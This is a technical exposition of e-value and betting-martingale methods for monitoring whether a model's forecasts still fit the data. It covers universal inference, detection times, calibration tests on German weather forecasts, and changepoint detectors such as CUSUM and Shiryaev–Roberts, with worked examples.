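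Part of the argument shows how to construct a martingale from any e-process. The first step is to compute, at each moment, the highest expected value a gambler could get by choosing when to stop from then on. These values form a supermartingale that is never smaller than the original e-process. Wherever the supermartingale's expected value falls, the gambler is giving money away. Adding that money back produces a martingale that is still valid and never smaller than the original e-process. If the null hypothesis includes many distributions, then under a mild technical condition every admissible e-process is the lowest of a set of martingales, one for each distribution.

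The result also covers alarm rules that aren't based on wealth. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm only if the first two intervals both miss. If the model is correct, the chance of this is 1%. The chance that the monitor will ever raise an alarm, given the data so far, divided by that 1%, starts at 1, rises to 10 if the first interval misses and reaches 100 if the second misses too. After a hit, it drops to 0 and stays there. This ratio is the wealth of a gambler who stakes everything on two misses in a row. The same calculation turns any rule with a lifetime false-alarm probability of α into a martingale that reaches 1/α when the alarm is raised.

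Admissibility is a weak recommendation, though. The two-miss rule is admissible, but it can't detect anything after the second day. A gambler who never bets also has an admissible e-process, since wealth that stays at 1 is a nonnegative martingale. The theorem implies that a sensible monitor should bet, but it doesn't show how to bet well.

### Tests that depend on earlier results

Suppose the gambler notices after a month of interval bets that most of the misses came on Mondays, and bets only on Mondays from then on. The earlier results have influenced the choice of the next test, which would make p-values from the two tests hard to combine, but the gambler can still multiply the e-values.

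Each new e-value must have an expected value of at most 1 given everything that happened before. Let W be the wealth so far and E the next e-value. Given the past, W is fixed, so the expected value of W × E is W times the expected value of E, which is at most W. The product is therefore still a supermartingale. As long as the gambler chooses each bet before seeing its outcome, past results may determine which bet comes next, how much to stake, whether to continue and even whether a different team takes over.

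In *Merging sequential e-values via martingales*, Vovk and Wang (2022) call e-values that meet this condition sequential and show that no valid way of combining them beats betting on them one after another. At each step, the gambler stakes a fraction s of the current wealth on the next e-value e and keeps the rest, which multiplies the wealth by 1 − s + s × e. Setting s = 1 at every step gives the product of the e-values.

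Multiplication fails when two e-values reuse the same data. If an e-value is 2 or 0 with equal probability, its expected value is 1. Multiplying it by itself gives 4 or 0, with an expected value of 2. Two tests that score the same forecasts can have this problem in a milder form, and averaging their e-values avoids it.

The gambler also has to carry forward the current wealth, not the highest wealth reached so far. A valid alarm can use the peak, because Ville's inequality bounds the probability that wealth ever reaches the alarm threshold. But the peak's expected value can exceed 1, so it isn't an e-value.

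### P-values and confidence sequences

The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, though usually a conservative one. Suppose 20 of the first 100 intervals miss. The gambler's wealth is then about 85, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.012. An ordinary binomial test on the same 100 days gives 0.002, but that value is valid only if the operator chose the number of days in advance. The betting p-value is larger because the method allows the operator to look every day. A monitor can use the reciprocal of the highest wealth so far as an anytime-valid p-value.

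*Hypothesis testing with e-values* also interprets p-values in terms of betting. Suppose that for every r between 0 and 1, a gambler can buy a bet that pays 1/r if the p-value is r or less, and nothing otherwise. Each bet is fair if chosen beforehand. A p-value of 0.01 corresponds to the bet that pays 100, but the gambler learns that this was the best bet only after seeing the data. The reciprocal of an ordinary p-value therefore overstates the evidence. Converting an anytime-valid p-value into an e-value requires a discount, for example with the formula 1/(2√p), which turns 0.01 into 5.

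Ordinary p-values also depend on what the experimenter would have done if the data had come out differently. In the textbook's example, a coin is tossed eight times and lands heads seven times, including the last five. If the plan was to toss eight times, the p-value for a fair coin is 0.035. If the plan was to stop after five heads in a row, it is 0.078. A gambler who bet on 80% heads from the start ends with 10.7 times their starting wealth under either plan. The p-value's dependence on the plan matters in practice because few operators could say exactly when they would have stopped looking at a dashboard.

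An alarm says little about the size of a fault. A confidence sequence gives a range for an unknown quantity after every observation, and with a stated probability all of these ranges contain the true value. One way to construct it is to bet against every possible value at once and keep the values against which the wealth has not reached 1/α. Take forecast errors that are normal with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean. Ramdas and colleagues give this range after t observations:

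average error ± √((1 + 1/t) × ln((t + 1)/α²) / t).

With α = 5%, the confidence sequence is ±0.33 after 100 observations, compared with ±0.20 for an ordinary 95% confidence interval. After 10,000 observations, the figures are ±0.039 and ±0.020. The confidence sequence is then about twice as wide, but an operator can read it every day and act on any reading.

### What a Bayesian model's own forecasts guarantee

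So far, the null hypothesis has given definite odds for every bet. A Bayesian model with unknown parameters also gives definite odds, because its marginal predictive distribution averages over the parameters using the prior. But a bound on the false alarm rate based on these odds holds only on average over the prior, so the rate can exceed the bound for some parameter values.

Suppose a machine fails at a constant but unknown rate, and the model gives all rates between 0 and 1 equal prior weight. A rival forecaster always predicts a 50% chance of failure. The gambler's wealth is the rival's probability for the data divided by the model's marginal probability. This ratio is a Bayes factor, the standard Bayesian measure of evidence, and Polson and colleagues show that such a ratio has an expected value of 1 under the marginal distribution. The 1% lifetime limit on false alarms therefore holds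 on average over failure rates drawn from the prior, but the chance of a false alarm can be much higher at particular rates.

If the true rate is 50%, a false alarm is certain, even though the model allows a constant rate of 50%. After n occasions with k failures, the wealth is (n + 1) × C(n, k) / 2ⁿ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to arrange the k failures. With 50 failures in 100 occasions, this is about 8. Whenever exactly half the occasions are failures, the wealth is about 0.8√n, which exceeds 100 from roughly the 15,700th occasion on. With a true rate of 50%, the number of failures returns to exactly half infinitely often, so the wealth eventually exceeds 100 and triggers an alarm. The probability of a false alarm, averaged over the prior, stays below 1% only because the prior very rarely produces a rate so close to 50%.

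Suppose the true theory has positive prior weight w. The marginal probability of any data is at least w times their probability under that theory, so the gambler's wealth is at most 1/w times what it would be in a game against that theory alone. By Ville's inequality, an alarm threshold of c then gives a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most 1/(w × c). With a prior weight of one quarter and a threshold of 100, the limit is 4%. With a prior weight of one in a million, the threshold has to be 100 million to keep the limit at 1%. The prior suggested for Scientist AI can give long theories far less weight than one in a million.

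The prior-averaged guarantee is enough if the operator wants to test the model's forecasts as issued, including the prior. To keep the chance of an alarm at or below 1% whichever of the model's theories is true, the operator needs a guarantee that holds for every parameter value.

### Guarantees for every parameter value

Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, obtain such a guarantee by changing the denominator. Instead of averaging over the parameters, they use the highest probability that any parameter value in the null hypothesis gives to the data so far. The running version is

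Wₜ = q₁(X₁) × … × qₜ(Xₜ) / max over θ of [p_θ(X₁) × … × p_θ(Xₜ)],

where the gambler chooses each forecast qᵢ before seeing Xᵢ. The maximum is at least as large as the probability under the true parameter value. So Wₜ is no larger than the wealth of a gambler betting against that value alone, which is a martingale. This makes Wₜ an e-process whichever parameter value is true.

In the machine example, the rival who always predicts 50% can no longer cause an alarm. Since 50% is one of the rates in the null hypothesis, the denominator is never smaller than the numerator, so the wealth never exceeds 1. A rival who is right about a changing rate can still win. Suppose this rival bets in advance on a failure rate of 40% for the first 50 occasions and 80% for the next 50, and the machine then fails 20 and 40 times. The best-fitting constant rate is 60%, and the rival's wealth against it is about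 5,600.

The method needs few assumptions. Wasserman and colleagues developed it for problems where the usual approximations for likelihood ratios fail, such as deciding how many bell curves a mixture contains. For a finished dataset, they choose the rival model using one half of the data and compare likelihoods on the other half.

The method loses sensitivity because the denominator uses parameters fitted to the data under test. In their example of a normal mean with many components, the confidence region has about twice the radius of the classical one. *Universal inference for variance components* (2025) recovers some power in a one-off test by multiplying the threshold by a random number between 0 and 1. A monitor couldn't draw a new number at every check, because each draw would add another chance of a false alarm.

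Reverse information projection takes a rival distribution Q and finds the distribution P* closest to it in relative entropy, among the distributions in the null hypothesis and, roughly speaking, their mixtures. The ratio Q/P* is an e-value because its expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, this e-value always exists, and it is never smaller than the one from universal inference for the same rival. In the interval example, the null hypothesis allows any miss rate up to 10%. The rate closest to the rival's 20% is therefore 10%, and the projection gives the original multipliers of 2 and 8/9.

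Sometimes P* is a mixture. Suppose the null hypothesis says that a machine fails at a constant rate of either 40% or 60%, and the rival predicts 50%. For a block of data of fixed size, P* gives the two rates equal weight, and the expected payoff is 1 under both. The payoff is a Bayes factor, but its prior is chosen to keep the expected payoff from exceeding 1 under either rate, not to express anyone's beliefs. If the 40% rate instead had a prior weight of 90%, the expected payoff from a single occasion would be 0.99 if the true rate is 40% and 1.06 if it is 60%.

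The fixed block size matters because the guarantee can fail if the gambler decides when to stop based on the outcomes so far. With equal weights, the payoff is always 1 after one occasion. After two, it is 0.96 if both outcomes are the same and 1.04 if they differ. If the true failure rate is 40%, and the gambler stops after one occasion when the machine works but waits for a second when it fails, the expected payoff is 1.004. This is above the limit of 1, so the running ratio isn't an e-process. A monitor can restore the guarantee by dividing the data into blocks of a size set in advance, calculating an e-value for each and multiplying them, but it can then raise an alarm only at the end of a block.

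## Choosing bets that detect real misfit quickly

Ville's inequality limits the false alarms from any fair bet, however poorly chosen. The choice of bet determines whether and how soon an alarm comes when the model is wrong. For example, if a model's 90% intervals are too wide, a gambler who bets that more than 10% of outcomes will fall outside them will keep losing and will probably never raise an alarm.

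### Growth rate and detection time

The gambler's wealth is a product of multipliers, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per observation. The expected size of a term under the true process is the growth rate g. By the law of large numbers, the natural logarithm of the wealth after n observations is close to n × g. An alarm requires a wealth of 1/α, so if g is positive,

detection time ≈ ln(1/α) / g.

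In the interval example, the multipliers are 2 for a miss and 8/9 for a hit. If the gambler's guess of a 20% miss rate is right, then

g = 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(8/9) ≈ 0.044.

Reaching the 1% alarm threshold of 100 takes about 4.6 / 0.044, or 104 observations, and overshoot adds a few more.

If the true miss rate is 11%, the same bet has a growth rate of −0.029. The model is still wrong, but the gambler's wealth typically falls by almost 3% per observation and has at most about a 3% chance of ever reaching 100. Expected wealth still rises, because 0.11 × 2 + 0.89 × 8/9 = 1.011. A few gamblers with unusually many misses would become rich enough to raise the average, while almost all the others would lose nearly everything. A monitor runs only once, so the growth rate is a better guide than expected wealth.

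A more modest bet would work better here. The table gives approximate detection times for three bets at a threshold of 100.

| True miss rate | Bet on 11% | Bet on 15% | Bet on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 8,500 | Probably never | Probably never |
| 15% | 960 | 380 | 1,200 |
| 20% | 450 | 130 | 104 |
| 30% | 220 | 56 | 37 |

The general rule uses relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution r and a model p, it is

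D(r‖p) = Σ r(x) × ln(r(x)/p(x)),

summed over all outcomes x. A gambler whose rival model is q has the growth rate D(r‖p) − D(r‖q). The wealth therefore grows if q is closer to the truth than p is, and it grows fastest, at the rate D(r‖p), if q is exactly right. For a true miss rate of 11%, D(r‖p) is only 0.00054, so even the best bet needs about 8,500 observations.

Polson and colleagues checked the detection-time formula by simulating a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. A gambler who uses this true probability bets against a model that assigns heads a 50% probability. For a threshold of 100, the formula predicts 101 tosses, and the average over 200,000 runs was 103.5. Individual runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 66 tosses.

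They also simulated a badly chosen bet. The coin gave heads 55% of the time, but the gambler bet as if it gave heads 80% of the time. The growth rate was −0.154 per toss, and none of 500 runs raised an alarm within 300 tosses. Even the ideal bet would need about 600 tosses to reach a threshold of 20, so 300 tosses would often have been too few even for that bet. But wealth would typically have grown under the ideal bet, whereas here it typically fell to about 10⁻²⁰, which left little chance of recovery.

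In the formula, the wait grows with the logarithm of the threshold, so stricter limits on false alarms lengthen it fairly little. Raising the threshold from 100 to 100 million, as a theory with a prior weight of one in a million required earlier, makes the wait only four times as long. Small misfits lengthen the wait much more, because relative entropy shrinks roughly with the square of the gap between model and truth. Halving the gap also makes the wait about four times as long.

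Even so, betting is far faster than the hundred strict daily checks described earlier, which would take 46 years on average to reveal a drift from 50% to 55%. If each of the hundred checks is instead a bet with an alarm threshold of 2,000, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5% over the system's whole lifetime, rather than over one year. A gambler who bets on 55% has a growth rate of 0.005 per forecast, so the bet reaches 2,000 after about 1,500 forecasts, or 15 days. This assumes that the gambler guessed 55% and started betting when the drift began. Detecting a change at an unknown time needs further methods, but there are good ways to handle a change of unknown size.

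### Learning the bet from past data

A plug-in bet uses an estimate of the rival model based on earlier observations. In the interval example, the gambler could bet each day on the share of misses so far. But if the first ten intervals all hit, this estimate gives a miss zero probability, so the first miss will reduce the gambler's wealth to zero, where it will stay. A standard remedy is to add one imaginary miss and one imaginary hit, so that after m misses in n days the gambler bets on a rate of (m + 1)/(n + 2). If 20 of the first 100 intervals miss, this gambler ends with a wealth of 8.5. The gambler who bet on 20% from the start ends with 85, ten times as much, because that gambler didn't have to learn the rate.

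This penalty grows roughly with the square root of the number of observations, whereas the wealth from a good bet grows exponentially. If the true miss rate is 20%, the learner needs about 150 observations instead of 104. If it is 11%, the learner needs about 17,000 instead of 8,500, but will eventually raise an alarm, unlike the gambler who always bets on a 20% miss rate.

The estimate used to set a bet must not include the outcome being bet on. Polson and colleagues tested a fair coin with a ratio that used the best-fitting probability of heads for all tosses so far, including the latest. At a threshold of 20, which should limit false alarms to 5%, this ratio gave a false alarm in 22.5% of runs. A bet fixed in advance gave one in 4.2%.

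### Spreading the stake over many bets

The gambler can instead divide the initial wealth among several bets, without moving money between them afterward. The total wealth is a mixture of the wealth from each bet, and it is still an e-process. With K equal parts, the total is always at least 1/K of what the best single bet would have reached with the full stake. The log of the total is therefore at most ln K below the log wealth of that best bet, however long the monitor runs.

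Splitting the stake equally among the three bets in the table leaves at least a third of the money that staking everything on the best one would have. By the formula, the wait is no more than about 128 observations if the true miss rate is 20%, and about 10,600 if it is 11%. Both waits are shorter than the learner's, because the three bets happen to include the right ones for these rates. But all three lose money if the true rate is 10.4%, so the mixture will probably never detect that misfit.

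A continuous mixture closes such gaps. If the gambler spreads the stake evenly over all miss rates from 0 to 100%, the wealth is exactly the same as that of the learner who adds one imaginary miss and one imaginary hit. Both end with 8.5 after 20 misses in 100 days.

The universal portfolio, which the information theorist Thomas Cover proposed for investors, mixes over strategies that keep a fixed fraction of wealth in each asset. Here the assets could be cash and a bet on a 20% miss rate. Keeping half the wealth in cash is equivalent to betting on a 15% miss rate, so a portfolio spread over all fractions covers every rate from 10% to 20%. After 20 misses in 100 days, it has about 39 times its starting wealth, compared with 8.5 times for the mixture over all rates. It gains by not betting on rates below 10% or far above 20%, but without bets below 10% it would do badly if the intervals were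 too wide.

Kazlauskaite (2026), in *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems*, applies a portfolio of this general kind to physical models. It tests the residuals, the differences between measurements and a fitted model's predictions. The portfolio divides the stake equally among 156 bets, each that the residuals follow a certain spatial pattern with a certain size and sign. Its log wealth is at most ln 156, or about 5, below that of the best single bet. This limit is large compared with the 5% threshold, which is only 3 on the same scale, but it doesn't grow as data accumulate.

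A coarse grid of sizes is enough because bets on a normal mean tolerate large errors. If the residuals have standard deviation σ and the true shift is d, a bet on a shift of a has the growth rate (2ad − a²)/(2σ²). This is positive for any a between 0 and 2d, and a bet on half the true shift still has three quarters of the maximum growth rate. If a is larger than 2d, the gambler loses in the long run. In an example from *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, an observation has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the model, the gambler bets on a mean of 5, and the observation is 2. The p-value is 0.023, which looks like evidence against the model, but the e-value is only 0.08.

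In one of Kazlauskaite's simulations, a wrong diffusion model fitted 501 measurements so closely that a common check on the overall size of the residuals accepted it in all 200 runs. One of the model's predictions was nevertheless off by 15%. The portfolio of bets raised an alarm every time, after a median of 44.5 measurements, while two sequential tests of residual size took medians of 136 and 192. With a correct model, the portfolio raised one false alarm in 200 runs. In a simulation of an ice stream, where the residuals were larger, one of the size tests was slightly faster than the portfolio (31.5 measurements against 37). The portfolio therefore helps most when the misfit is small but has a recognisable pattern. It can't detect an error that doesn't overlap with any of its patterns.

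### Bets on forecast calibration

A gambler betting against a forecaster whose PITs should be uniform needs a probability density on the interval from 0 to 1. The payoff is the density's value at the next PIT. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, use two plug-in densities, both estimated from the earlier PITs. The first is a beta distribution, whose two parameters can produce all the common histogram shapes, including a slope, a hump and a U. The second is a kernel density, essentially a smoothed histogram, which can take any shape but needs more data. Both methods place no bets for the first ten observations and then keep a shrinking share of the wealth in cash, so that one surprising PIT can't wipe out the wealth.

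On 360 simulated forecasts, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected bias better than the beta and kernel bets did, but both bets were better at detecting forecasts with the wrong spread. The beta bets were usually stronger than the kernel bets. These results count an alarm at any time up to the 360th forecast. When judged only by their final wealth, the bets rejected wrong forecasts less often than the standard tests did.

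When forecasts are made several steps ahead, the gambler has to place new bets before the previous ones have paid out. For forecasts seven days ahead, Arnold and colleagues therefore divide the days into seven interleaved streams, multiply the payoffs within each stream and average the seven results. Averaging builds up evidence more slowly than multiplying, so detecting misfit takes about seven times as long as it would for one-day-ahead forecasts with the same growth rate.

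The average is also not an e-process, because someone can stop before counting a bet that already looks likely to lose. For example, today's weather may already suggest that yesterday's bet on next week will lose. Arnold and colleagues therefore require the operator to include the bets still outstanding at the time of stopping. Alternatively, the operator can average the highest wealth each stream has reached and multiply the threshold by e × ln h, where h is the number of steps ahead and e is about 2.718. For seven-day forecasts and α = 1%, the threshold rises from 100 to about 530.

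Arnold and colleagues applied the kernel bets to one- to three-day forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and precipitation at 22 German weather stations. The forecasts came from 50 runs of a European weather model with slightly different starting points, adjusted by a statistical correction fitted to data up to 2008. The test ran from 2009 to March 2014, and they reserved the first year for learning the shape of the PITs.

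On the island of Helgoland, temperatures were often higher than the one-day forecasts predicted. The betting wealth rose in the first half of each year but not in the second, which showed that the bias was seasonal. The correction already treated April to September separately from October to March, but this split didn't match the bias, which ran from January to June.

In Schwerin, the PIT histogram for one-day wind forecasts looked almost flat over the whole period, and the final wealth was close to zero. Yet at the end of 2011 the wealth had exceeded 10 million. The forecasts had been biased in one direction until then and in the other afterwards, so the errors cancelled in the histogram. This was the most striking of 198 combinations of station, variable and horizon, so selection could explain part of the result, but 10 million is strong evidence even after dividing by 198.

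The later losses at Schwerin also show a weakness of plug-in bets. After the bias reversed, the gambler kept betting on the old one because the estimate used all past data. Falling wealth therefore doesn't mean the forecasts have become correct. A monitor that raised an alarm when wealth reached 100 would have caught the first bias, but one that began shortly before the reversal might have taken a long time to catch the second.

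### The price of unlimited looks

A test designed for one look, or for a planned series of looks, can use a lower threshold than a test that must stay valid forever. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, compared the two kinds of test in simulated trials where 45% of treated patients and 30% of control patients responded. Each trial had up to 200 patients per group and 20 evenly spaced looks, with false alarms limited to 2.5%. A group-sequential test, which sets its thresholds in advance for a planned series of looks, detected the effect in 86.1% of trials. The betting test detected it in 72.3%, even though it used the bet with the highest growth rate for the true effect. Both stopped after about 140 patients per group on average. Under continuous monitoring, the betting test had more power.

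*Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) gives an example in which a fixed-sample test needs 2,676 observations to detect an effect with 95% probability. An anytime-valid test checked only once, at that sample size, detects the effect with 73% probability. If the operator checks it throughout and lets it run as long as necessary, it needs fewer observations on average than the fixed-sample test. The reduction is largest when the effect is larger than the planners expected.

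Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, report a much larger gap in power for testing a normal mean, with 90% for a fixed-sample test and 44% for an e-process. They say existing anytime-valid methods often need nearly twice as many observations to match a fixed-sample test. But much of the gap in their example seems to come from the choice of bet. Their figures are consistent with a test of 500 observations at the 5% level, where a bet on the true effect would raise an alarm in about 78% of runs.

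A test with a planned end can close some of the remaining gap. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) shows how to turn any fixed-sample test into an anytime-valid one that reaches the same decision at the final observation. At each moment, the method calculates the probability that the original test will reject, given the data so far and assuming the null hypothesis holds from then on. Holmes and Walker use the same probability but set the alarm threshold by simulation. Their test had 91% power with a maximum sample about 2% larger than the fixed test's. In *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment*, Baas (2026) keeps the betting framework but chooses each stake based on current wealth and the number of patients left. In small trials, these bets outperform those with the highest growth rate.

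All these improvements depend on knowing when the data will end. A test that matches a fixed-sample test at observation 500 has settled its bet by then and can't respond to later observations. A monitor with no planned end has to keep some money for later bets, which makes it slower to detect a misfit that is present from the start.

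## One false alarm ever, or one every so often

A model can work well for months before the process behind the data changes and its forecasts go wrong. The moment of that change is the changepoint, and the detection delay is the number of observations from then until the alarm. A gambler who has bet against the model since deployment reacts slowly to a late changepoint, because the bets lose money while the model is right.

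In the interval example, the gambler bets that 90% intervals miss 20% of the time. While they miss 10% of the time, as they should, the growth rate of this bet is

0.1 × ln 2 + 0.9 × ln(8/9) ≈ −0.037.

After 1,000 observations of sound operation, the wealth has typically fallen to about 10⁻¹⁶. If the miss rate then rises to 20%, the wealth grows at the rate of 0.044 found earlier. It takes about 826 observations to climb back to 1 and another 104 to reach the alarm threshold of 100. Every 100 observations of sound operation therefore add about 83 to the delay. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) prove in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that, for a family of constant bets, the expected delay grows in proportion to the length of the sound period.

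A gambler who learns the miss rate from past data loses less, because the estimate settles near 10% and the bets become very small. But the estimate adapts slowly to a late change, as it did with the Schwerin wind forecasts. This gambler takes about 150 observations to detect a fault present from the start, about 500 to detect one that begins after 1,000 sound observations, and about 4,500 to detect one that begins after 100,000.

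### Starting a new bet at every moment

A gambler who knew when the fault would begin would wait until then to bet. Since nobody knows, the remedy is to start a new bet at every moment, so that one of them starts when the fault does.

Let eₜ be the e-value from observation t. In the interval example, eₜ is 2 for a miss and 8/9 for a hit. A bet of 1 that starts at time s is worth eₛ × … × eₜ at time t. Three common methods combine these bets into a running total. Each starts at 0 and computes the new total from only the previous total and the latest e-value.

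| Method | Recursion | How it combines the bets | Guarantee with an alarm threshold of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiryaev–Roberts | Rₜ = eₜ × (Rₜ₋₁ + 1) | Adds them all up | Average run length of at least A |
| CUSUM | Cₜ = eₜ × max(Cₜ₋₁, 1) | Keeps the most successful one | Average run length of at least A |
| Weighted | Mₜ = eₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + wₜ), where the weights sum to 1 | Adds them up, with a stake of wₜ for the bet that starts at time t | Lifetime false-alarm probability of at most 1/A |

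In the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion, the gambler adds a new stake of 1 before each observation, and eₜ multiplies the new stake along with the older bets. In CUSUM, the gambler replaces the old bet with a new bet of 1 whenever the old one is worth less than 1. The weighted recursion works like Shiryaev–Roberts, except that the new stakes come out of a fixed budget of 1.

E. S. Page introduced CUSUM in 1954 for industrial inspection. The name is short for "cumulative sum", because the usual version adds up the logarithms of the e-values. Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts developed the other classical method in the 1960s. Both methods used likelihood ratios, so each is Wald's sequential test restarted at every observation.

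The next table covers ten days in which the first six intervals hit and three of the last four miss. The weight for day t is 1/(t(t + 1)), so the weights start at 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | hit | hit | hit | hit | hit | hit | miss | miss | hit | miss |
| One bet from day 1 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 1.97 | 1.75 | 3.51 |
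| CUSUM | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3.56 | 7.11 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | 0.89 | 1.68 | 2.38 | 3.01 | 3.56 | 4.05 | 10.11 | 22.22 | 20.64 | 43.27 |
| Weighted | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 1.99 | 1.78 | 3.58 |

CUSUM never falls below 0.89, so it loses almost nothing on quiet days. The Shiryaev–Roberts total rises even on days when the interval hits, because new money keeps coming in, so a high value is weaker evidence than the same value of an ordinary e-process. The weighted total is barely ahead of the single bet after ten days. Its lead is clearer after long quiet periods, when the single bet has lost nearly everything.

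The recursions require all bets in progress to use the same e-value for each observation. If the monitor instead adjusts each bet using the data since that bet began, it has to track each one separately. To reduce computation, it can run one recursion for each of a few fixed bets, such as the earlier bets on 11%, 15% and 20%, and average the totals without losing the guarantee.

### What an average run length promises

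The average run length, or ARL, is the expected time to the first false alarm when nothing changes. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, derive the guarantee for Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM from a broader definition. An e-detector is a nonnegative running statistic D that satisfies

expected value of D at time τ ≤ expected value of τ

for every stopping time τ, as long as nothing changes. An e-process can never have an expected value above 1, whereas the limit for an e-detector rises by 1 with each observation.

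The Shiryaev–Roberts total meets this definition because the gambler pays in 1 per observation and plays only fair or unfavourable games. The expected money on the table at time τ therefore can't exceed the expected amount paid in, which is the expected value of τ. In more detail, the gambler knows before observation s whether the monitor is still running, and so whether a bet starts at time s. Any bet that does start has an expected value of at most 1 at time τ. Adding these up gives

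E[R at time τ] ≤ P(τ ≥ 1) + P(τ ≥ 2) + P(τ ≥ 3) + … = E[τ].

CUSUM is also an e-detector, because the largest bet can't be worth more than all of them together.

Now let N be the time at which an e-detector first reaches A. Its value at that moment is at least A, so

A ≤ E[D at time N] ≤ E[N],

and the average run length is at least A. If there is some chance that the alarm never comes, E[N] is infinite and the claim holds anyway.

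The same argument limits early false alarms. Suppose the gambler stops at the alarm or after m observations, whichever comes first. The expected value of D at that point is at most m, and D is at least A if the alarm has come. So

P(false alarm within m observations) ≤ m/A.

With a threshold of 100,000, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% in the first 1,000 observations and at most 10% in the first 10,000. The same argument covers a monitor that restarts from zero after each alarm. The gambler collects at least the threshold A at each alarm but pays in only n over n observations, so the expected number of false alarms in that period is at most n/A.

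For CUSUM, a threshold of A is often much stricter than necessary. In an extreme case given by Shin and colleagues, every e-value is 1, so the Shiryaev–Roberts total reaches A at time A while CUSUM stays at 1 forever. In the interval example, CUSUM's average run length is, by direct calculation, at least 28 times its threshold, so a threshold of 3,600 is enough for an average run length of 100,000. If the distributions before and after the change are both known, CUSUM with an exact threshold has the shortest worst-case delay of any monitor with the same average run length.

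Setting an exact threshold requires knowing the distribution of the data during the sound period, which operators often don't. Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts in that case, because with the same threshold it always raises the alarm at least as early as CUSUM. They tested an e-detector on the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. The null hypothesis was that the team lost by at least one point on average, and the only other assumption was that no game ended with a margin above 80 points. A threshold of 1,000 guaranteed an average of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons, before a false alarm. The detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the team's first after its star player LeBron James returned.

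### How an average can hide early false alarms

An average run length on its own doesn't imply the m/A limit. Suppose a monitor tosses a coin at the start, then raises a false alarm at the first observation if the coin lands heads, or at observation 200,000 if it lands tails. Its average run length is just over 100,000, yet it has a 50% chance of raising a false alarm immediately. The long runs offset the short ones in the average, but they don't help an operator whose monitor raises a false alarm on the first day.

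*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) constructs a subtler case. Each observation contains a random number and an infinite list of bits. In the sound state, one particular but unknown bit is always 1, and the others are fair coin tosses. After the fault, all the bits are fair coin tosses.

The monitor uses the first random number to pick a bit to watch. It raises an alarm the first time that bit is 0, or at a distant deadline if that hasn't happened by then. Unless it picks the special bit, it raises a false alarm after two observations on average. If it does, it runs until the deadline, which is late enough to bring the average run length up to the required level. After a real fault, the average delay is at most two observations.

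This monitor has an excellent average run length and delay, but its chance of a false alarm at the first observation can be close to one half, and no test on a finite amount of data can reliably distinguish the fault from every possible sound state. An operator comparing monitors should therefore also ask for the m/A limit, which is satisfied by any monitor that raises its alarm when an e-detector reaches A.

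### A limit for the whole lifetime

Even with the m/A limit, a monitor that never stops is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. In the interval example, 17 misses in a row take both CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts above 100,000 from any starting point, and a sound model will produce such a run if it is monitored for long enough.

The weighted recursion avoids this because the gambler never adds new money. The gambler starts with wealth 1 and keeps wₛ of it in cash until the bet at time s starts. The total wealth at time t is Mₜ plus the cash for bets that haven't started. Moving money from cash into a fair bet doesn't change its expected value, so the total wealth is a test supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The same bound holds for Mₜ, which is never larger than the total.

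*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) presents the two guarantees as versions of one method. Stakes of 1 control the average run length, while stakes that sum to at most 1 control the lifetime false-alarm probability.

### The price of a late fault

Under Shiryaev–Roberts or CUSUM, the bet that begins when the fault does has a stake of 1 and triggers the alarm once it grows to A. This takes about ln(A)/g observations, according to the detection-time formula. With g = 0.044 and an average run length of 100,000, the delay is about 259 observations, regardless of how long the model ran before the fault. Raising the average run length to a million adds only about 52 observations.

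Under the weighted recursion, that bet starts with only wₜ and has to reach 1/α. The delay is therefore about

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/wₜ)) / g.

The choice of weights matters a great deal. If each weight is half the one before, ln(1/wₜ) grows in proportion to t, and a fault after 100,000 observations would take about 1.6 million more to detect. The weights should shrink as slowly as possible, but they have to sum to 1. If they never increase, the first t weights are all at least wₜ, so t × wₜ ≤ 1 and the cost ln(1/wₜ) is at least ln t. For a 1% lifetime limit and a fault after 100,000 observations, the delay is at least about

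(ln 100 + ln 100,000) / 0.044 ≈ 363 observations.

Liu and colleagues choose the weights

wₜ = ln 2 × (1/ln(t + 1) − 1/ln(t + 2)).

These weights sum to exactly 1 because each subtracted term cancels the next weight's first term. Their penalty is about ln t + 2 ln ln t, plus a small constant. The last column of the table uses these weights.

| Sound observations before the fault | One bet from deployment, 1% lifetime limit | Shiryaev–Roberts, average run length of 100,000 | Weighted, 1% lifetime limit |
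|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104 | 259 | 126 |
| 1,000 | 930 | 259 | 355 |
| 100,000 | 83,000 | 259 | 481 |
| 10 million | 8.3 million | 259 | 600 |

The figures in the last two columns are somewhat too high because they count only the bet that starts exactly at the fault. Bets that start a little earlier or later also make money, so the alarm comes sooner. With its exact threshold of 3,600, CUSUM would take about 184 observations.

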